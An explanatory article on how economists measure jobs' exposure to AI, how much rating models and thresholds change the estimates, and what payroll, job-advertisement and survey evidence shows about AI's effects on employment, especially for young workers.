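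| Hatzius and colleagues for Goldman Sachs, 2023 | Portions of work, added up into full-time jobs | Generative AI | US and Europe, extended to the world | The bank's economists | 13 of 39 activities, up to difficulty 4 of 7 | 18 percent of work; 300 million full-time jobs |
| ILO study, 2023 | People in occupations open to automation or assistance | Generative AI | World | GPT-4 | High scores on nearly all tasks for automation; widely varying scores for assistance | About 2 percent for automation; about 13 percent for assistance |
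| ILO index, 2025 | People in exposed occupations | Generative AI | World | Workers, experts and an AI assistant | Any of four exposure levels, or only the highest | About 25 percent for any level; 3.3 percent for the highest |
| OECD *Employment Outlook*, 2023 | People in high-risk occupations | All automation technologies | OECD members | Experts | More than 25 of about 100 skills and abilities easy to automate | 27 percent of employment |
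| *The OECD AI exposure measure*, 2026 | Distance between AI's abilities and a job's requirements | AI, including robotics | Scores for occupations, not countries | OECD staff and experts, for AI's abilities | None; a lower gap means higher exposure | Lowest gap for office and administrative work; highest, 6.4, for community and social services |

The choice of threshold alone can change an estimate severalfold. In the ILO's 2025 index, the share of workers with any exposure is almost eight times the share with the highest level.

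The AI indices agree somewhat better on which jobs are exposed. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared several of them with wages, and the ILO lists the results. The correlation was 0.54 for an early version of the AIOE and 0.28 for the ILO's 2023 scores, so both tend to be higher for better-paid jobs. Frey and Osborne's older estimates of computerisation had a correlation of −0.56, so they tended to be higher for lower-paid jobs.

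### How much do the ratings matter?

Many studies of AI and work use ratings that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023. Eloundou's team had GPT-4 judge whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality. A task counts as one if the model could do this alone, half if it would need additional software or the ability to handle images, and zero otherwise.

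In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (2026), Yin, Vu and Persico had several AI models apply this rubric to the same tasks. Mean exposure was 3.6 times as high with one model as with another, and agreement between models was as low as 57 percent. Yin's article for IZA World of Labor, *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), lists the models as GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Depending on the model, between 14 and 51 percent of occupations had high direct exposure.

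The economists' findings on employment in American counties also depended on the model. They found a significant negative effect using one model's ratings and a positive effect, too uncertain to distinguish from zero, using another's. Yin's article calls the positive result a prediction of employment gains, which is stronger than the working paper's wording.

These findings apply to indices that AI models rate, which excludes the IMF's because people made the ratings behind the AIOE. The problem is most serious for the ILO's 2023 study, which relied mainly on GPT-4, and may affect the 2025 index to a lesser extent.

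Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, examined a choice that remains even when everyone accepts the same ratings. Eloundou and colleagues gave half credit to tasks that would need more software, but no data can show that half is the right amount. With *d* as the credit, an occupation's score is:

Score = share of work AI can speed up alone + *d* × share that needs more software or image handling

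Suppose AI alone could speed up 30 percent of a job, and additional software would extend this to another 50 percent. The job scores 0.30 if the additional 50 percent isn't counted, 0.55 if it is counted at half weight and 0.80 if it is counted in full. If researchers count every occupation above 0.5 as exposed, the job is exposed under the second and third methods but not the first.

Mouchel and colleagues repeated this calculation for the whole American workforce, first with GPT-4's original ratings and then with their own, which average the ratings of seven open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download).

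| Credit for tasks that need more software or image handling | Exposed workers, GPT-4's 2023 ratings (millions) | Exposed workers, seven newer models (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 13.9 |
| Half | 36.2 | 39.0 |
| Full | 74.1 | 48.7 |

With GPT-4's ratings, the share of workers exposed ranges from about 4 percent to 57 percent for the same jobs and the same AI. The newer ratings are less sensitive because they put fewer tasks in the disputed category, 12 to 24 percent depending on the model, compared with 41 percent in GPT-4's ratings. The newer rubric also assumes an AI system that can already browse the web and use ordinary office programs.

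The results also depend on the instructions the models receive. Mouchel and colleagues gave the seven models news and research passages and details about each workplace, and told them to break every task into steps. Without this help, the same models put 69 million workers in exposed occupations instead of 39 million.

The IMF's index gives no weight to software that has not yet been built, so these numbers do not provide a margin of error for the 40 percent. However, the IMF's use of the median as a cutoff is just as much a choice.

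## Does exposure to AI predict job loss?

The ILO, which publishes one of the best-known sets of exposure scores, warned in its February 2026 brief that such scores "should not be used to forecast job losses". They measure what AI could technically do, not wages, the price of AI or how much more customers will buy if a product gets cheaper. Exposure leads to job loss only if a firm finds AI cheaper than the worker, reorganises the work around it and then needs fewer people to produce what it sells.

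A low exposure score doesn't guarantee that a job is safe either. The brief gives the example of typewriter mechanics, who lost their work because offices stopped using typewriters, not because a machine could repair them. AI can also hurt workers indirectly. If it displaces accountants and paralegals, they may compete with workers in auditing or compliance for jobs.

### When is AI cheaper than the worker?

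In January 2024, the month of the IMF's note, Maja Svanberg and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) estimated where computer vision, software that interprets images, would save money. For each visual task, they compared the cost of building and running a sufficiently accurate system with the wages of the people doing the task.

One of their examples was a small bakery whose five bakers each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6 percent of their time checking ingredients by eye. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year, far less than a custom-built system would cost. The researchers found that the visual tasks worth automating accounted for only 23 percent of the wages American businesses pay for such tasks.

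That percentage is now out of date. The study was based on the cost of systems that engineers had to adapt to each task, while many general-purpose models now accept images and are priced by use. If a system cost $100,000 a year and the price halved every year, it would cost $12,500 a year after three years, and the bakery would save money. But a firm still has to compare the cost of a system with the amount it would save, and an exposure score includes neither.

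### Cheaper output can mean more jobs

Even when AI saves labour, the effect on jobs depends on demand. The economist James Bessen has shown this with historical cases. In the nineteenth century, machines took over 98 percent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth in the United States, yet the number of weavers grew because people bought so much more of the cheaper cloth. Weaving jobs declined later, once people had most of the cloth they wanted and lower prices no longer raised sales much.

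Suppose two industries each employ 100 people, who each produce 10 units a year. AI raises each person's output to 12.5 units, and both industries cut their prices.

| | Units sold before | Jobs before | Units sold after | Jobs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, where sales rise by 5 percent | 1,000 | 100 | 1,050 | 84 |
| Legal advice, where sales rise by 50 percent | 1,000 | 100 | 1,500 | 120 |

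Workers in both industries became 25 percent more productive, so employment grows only if sales rise by more than 25 percent. The economist Alex Imas argued in 2026 that exposure is a poor guide to what happens to jobs without data on demand. In this example, that means data on how much more customers buy when the price falls.

The effect on jobs also depends on which tasks AI takes over. David Autor and Neil Thompson argued in 2025 that if AI removes the simpler tasks in an occupation and leaves the expert ones, wages may rise while employment falls. If it removes the expert tasks, more people can do the job, so wages may fall while employment rises. An exposure score that adds up tasks without regard to expertise would not distinguish between the two cases.

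### Does the AIOE measure AI?

Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, tested whether the AIOE, the index behind the IMF's figure, measures anything more than how much thinking a job requires. Office jobs involve a lot of reading, writing and reasoning, so an index of exposure to AI should rank them high, and an index of how much thinking a job requires would produce a similar ranking.

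He compared 773 occupations and found a correlation of 0.85 between the AIOE and an index of cognitive ability, and of −0.91 with an index of manual ability. Cognitive ability alone can therefore account for about 72 percent of the variation in the AIOE. A single common factor captures about 88 percent of the variation across the AI applications in the AIOE, so much the same jobs rank high whether the application is translation or chess.

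Jobs with higher AIOE scores pay better, but when Rai compared jobs with similar cognitive content, those with higher scores paid less. Some researchers had noticed that wages in more and less exposed jobs were already diverging before ChatGPT, which might suggest that the index predicted AI's effects. This divergence also almost disappeared when Rai compared cognitively similar jobs.

The ratings by Eloundou's team had a somewhat weaker correlation with cognitive ability, at 0.70. An older index by Michael Webb, based on the wording of patents, had a correlation of only 0.13. Rai did not test whether Webb's index measures exposure to AI correctly, so the low correlation does not show that it is better.

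Much of what AI does is cognitive work, so a strong link between the index and cognitive work is reasonable, but it causes a problem when economists use the index to look for AI's effects. If higher interest rates made banks and software firms stop hiring, jobs with high AIOE scores would decline relative to roofing and bricklaying, and the decline would look like an effect of AI. To separate AI's effects from those of other changes, economists need jobs that demand similar amounts of thinking but differ in their exposure to AI, and there are few of these if Rai is right.

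### Young workers in the United States

The best-known evidence on employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The three Stanford economists use monthly records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, mainly using ratings by Eloundou's team.

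They find no sign of widespread displacement. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment grew about 6 percent in the whole sample and about 4 percent in the most exposed group.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups therefore ended about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent.

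The shortfall comes mainly from weaker hiring. Young workers in the most exposed jobs did not become more likely to leave or lose them than those in the least exposed jobs. Most of the people affected were therefore never hired into the most exposed jobs, and some of them found other work. Total employment in this age group fell by only 1.9 percent.

The study's headline number has changed several times. Earlier versions adjusted for events that affected whole firms and gave 13 percent, then 16 percent. The August 2026 version uses the simpler comparison above, which gives 15 percent for July 2025 and 19 percent for June 2026. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* reports that, in the February 2026 version, the economists acknowledged that declines before 2024 were probably due to the wider economy and not to AI.

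The economists still don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The next table gives the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25, before and after they adjusted for other features of the jobs.

| What the comparison allows for | Difference in growth (percentage points) | Statistically different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
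| Nothing | −17.9 | Yes |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | Yes |
| Working from home | −15.2 | Yes |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | Only weakly |
| All three | −8.0 | No |

Accounting for education roughly halves the difference. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that something other than AI may have hurt graduate jobs, or that AI may hurt them because it is good at what people learn from textbooks. Rai's criticism applies here too, because an index that closely follows cognitive work makes it hard to tell which explanation is right.

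How people use AI is a better guide to job loss than exposure alone. The economists used Anthropic's data on whether people in each occupation mostly delegate tasks to its Claude models or work on tasks with them. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where delegation was common. Where collaboration was common, young workers showed no similar decline, and employment of workers over 40 tended to grow. These findings support the IMF's decision to separate exposure from complementarity, though they do not test the IMF's own complementarity scores.

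The sample also over-represents large firms and exposed occupations. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) adds that the gap is smaller in national surveys, and that estimates accounting for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method.

### Interest rates or AI?

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, offer the most detailed alternative explanation. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI, so they have an interest in the question, but anyone can check their argument about timing. Using the same exposure ratings and 238 million American job advertisements from September 2019 to August 2025, they found that advertisements for the most exposed jobs peaked in March and April 2022, at least seven months before ChatGPT came out. The US Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates in March.

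The two economists argue that exposed jobs are especially sensitive to interest rates. About 38 percent of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance, and professional and technical services, compared with less than 2 percent in the least exposed fifth. They also doubt that firms could have reorganised so quickly. In late 2023, fewer than 6 percent of businesses with at least 250 employees told the US Census Bureau that they had recently used AI to produce goods or services.

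They also show how a general hiring freeze can look like a problem specific to the young. In a hypothetical occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, suppose nobody joins or leaves for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the number of workers aged 22 to 25 falls by a quarter, even though employers have treated every age alike. In the job advertisements, openings for junior and senior staff in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel.

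The interest-rate explanation is convincing for 2022 and early 2023, but less so for the period that followed. The gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked, and allowing for interest rates barely changed it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, but the objection based on education is still harder to answer than the one based on interest rates.

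### Studies of unemployment and actual AI use

Some researchers avoid the weaknesses of exposure indices by not relying on them. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a national survey to compare recent American graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees. Unemployment among the recent graduates did not rise significantly relative to either group in June, July and August 2026, even when the economists counted people who wanted a job but were not looking for one. They also examined AI exposure and remote work by occupation, and found some evidence linking higher unemployment to remote work.

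These results can be compatible with the payroll data. A graduate who can't find a job in software and goes to work in a shop adds to the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured, but is not unemployed.

Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, also looked at the whole American labour market and found no discernible break in employment trends after ChatGPT's release, as Iscenko and Curto Millet report. The Yale team's main test measures how quickly the mix of occupations changes, so it does not need an exposure index. The team also compared exposure ratings with data on actual AI use, and the two did not always match.

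In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked data on AI use to records of individual workers. They found effects on earnings and hours very close to zero, and no change in job creation or destruction at workplaces that adopted AI. Employment of young workers did fall, but AI did not explain the decline. Comparing users with non-users is more direct than comparing exposure scores, but firms that adopt AI may have been growing faster anyway, and firms that have not adopted it may already be hiring less because they expect to adopt it.

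Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic combined the two approaches in 2026. Their measure starts with the tasks that AI could do in theory and gives more weight to those that people use Claude for at work. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, but some signs of slower hiring of young people. The measure depends on who uses Claude, so it may miss occupations where workers prefer another company's AI.

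Evidence from Europe is mixed. *Across the Atlantic*, by Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues, studied online career profiles from large firms up to October 2025, using the ratings by Eloundou's team and an index based on the tone of news coverage. Early-career employment fell more in the more exposed groups in both the United States and the European Union, and by similar amounts after allowing for changes affecting whole firms. The paper also cites a British study that found fewer junior jobs, and a Finnish one that found no clear difference between more and less exposed occupations in the two years after ChatGPT's release.

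Some results point to job gains. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) cites a study by Johnston and Makridis in which American sectors with more exposure to AI added jobs up to 2024. This doesn't contradict the payroll study either, because a sector can grow while employment falls among its youngest workers.

### The IMF's test in Asia

The IMF itself has come closest to testing the 40 percent figure. For its October 2026 outlook for Asia and the Pacific, it examined about 40 million online job advertisements in 19 economies, up to April 2026. Lee (2026) reports in *IMF 아시아 AI 일자리 보고서* that the IMF measured exposure with the method of Pizzinelli and colleagues, which uses the AIOE and is also the basis of the 40 percent figure.

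The IMF's economists compared advertisements for more and less exposed jobs in the same country, industry and month, and accounted for remote work. Advertisements for the two groups followed almost the same trend until ChatGPT's release. Those for the more exposed jobs began to fall behind in 2024 and 2025, and the gap reached nearly 10 percent.

In China Daily's *Asia-Pacific urged to ready workers for AI* (2026), Krishna Srinivasan, who heads the IMF's Asia and Pacific department, describes the result as employer demand being "down 10 percent". The 10 percent fall is relative to less exposed jobs, so if advertisements for those had risen by 20 percent, advertisements for exposed jobs would still have risen by 8 percent. Fewer advertisements also do not necessarily mean anyone has lost a job.

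Lee reports that the gap appeared around the time AI could handle tasks that take a person an hour, and did not widen further when AI could handle tasks that take a day. Srinivasan concludes that "AI is reshaping work more than eliminating it". That may be right, but firms may also need more time to make use of the newer systems. Only about 6 percent of firms were asking for AI skills, and their hiring grew faster than that of other firms.

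The result suggests that the AIOE can identify jobs for which demand later weakens, at least relative to other jobs. The weakening is harder to attribute to the interest rate rises of 2022, because the gap opened so much later. But Rai's objection still applies, because comparing jobs within one industry removes the effects of shocks to the whole industry but not of shocks to office staff in every industry.

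Changemakr Asia's *Nearly 80 Million ASEAN Workers Face Generative AI Exposure* reports that the ILO found little evidence of widespread displacement in Southeast Asia, even though many workers there are in exposed occupations.

### What exposure scores are good for

Data on employment and AI use describe what has already happened. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (Mouchel et al., 2026) argues that usage data therefore cannot replace exposure scores. If a government office has not yet allowed its clerks to use AI, its usage will be zero, even if AI could do half their work. An exposure score can flag their jobs before the office changes its rules.

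The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research and grant-making organisation, argues that exposure scores are a useful substitute for detailed public data on how workers and firms use AI, which the United States lacks. It says the scores can help governments decide where to direct support, but it also calls them "conjecture" and wants better data to replace them.

An early warning is useful only if it is reasonably accurate and up to date. Mouchel and the other researchers want every score to be based on outside evidence, open to inspection and rechecked regularly as AI improves. But Lund and colleagues (2026) find in *AI Exposure Scores* that policy research still relies on the ratings Eloundou's team published in 2023, while newer methods get little attention outside the research community.

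In the American payroll data, employment of young people later fell behind in the occupations with high exposure ratings, whatever the cause. But a government that had used the ratings alone to choose whom to retrain would also have chosen workers aged 35 to 49 in the same occupations, whose employment grew. The ILO therefore recommends combining exposure scores with data on employment, wages, job changes and AI adoption. Early notice could matter most where people rarely change occupation. In the Asian economies the IMF studied, only about 5 percent of workers do so in a year, and the IMF found no visible movement towards less exposed jobs.
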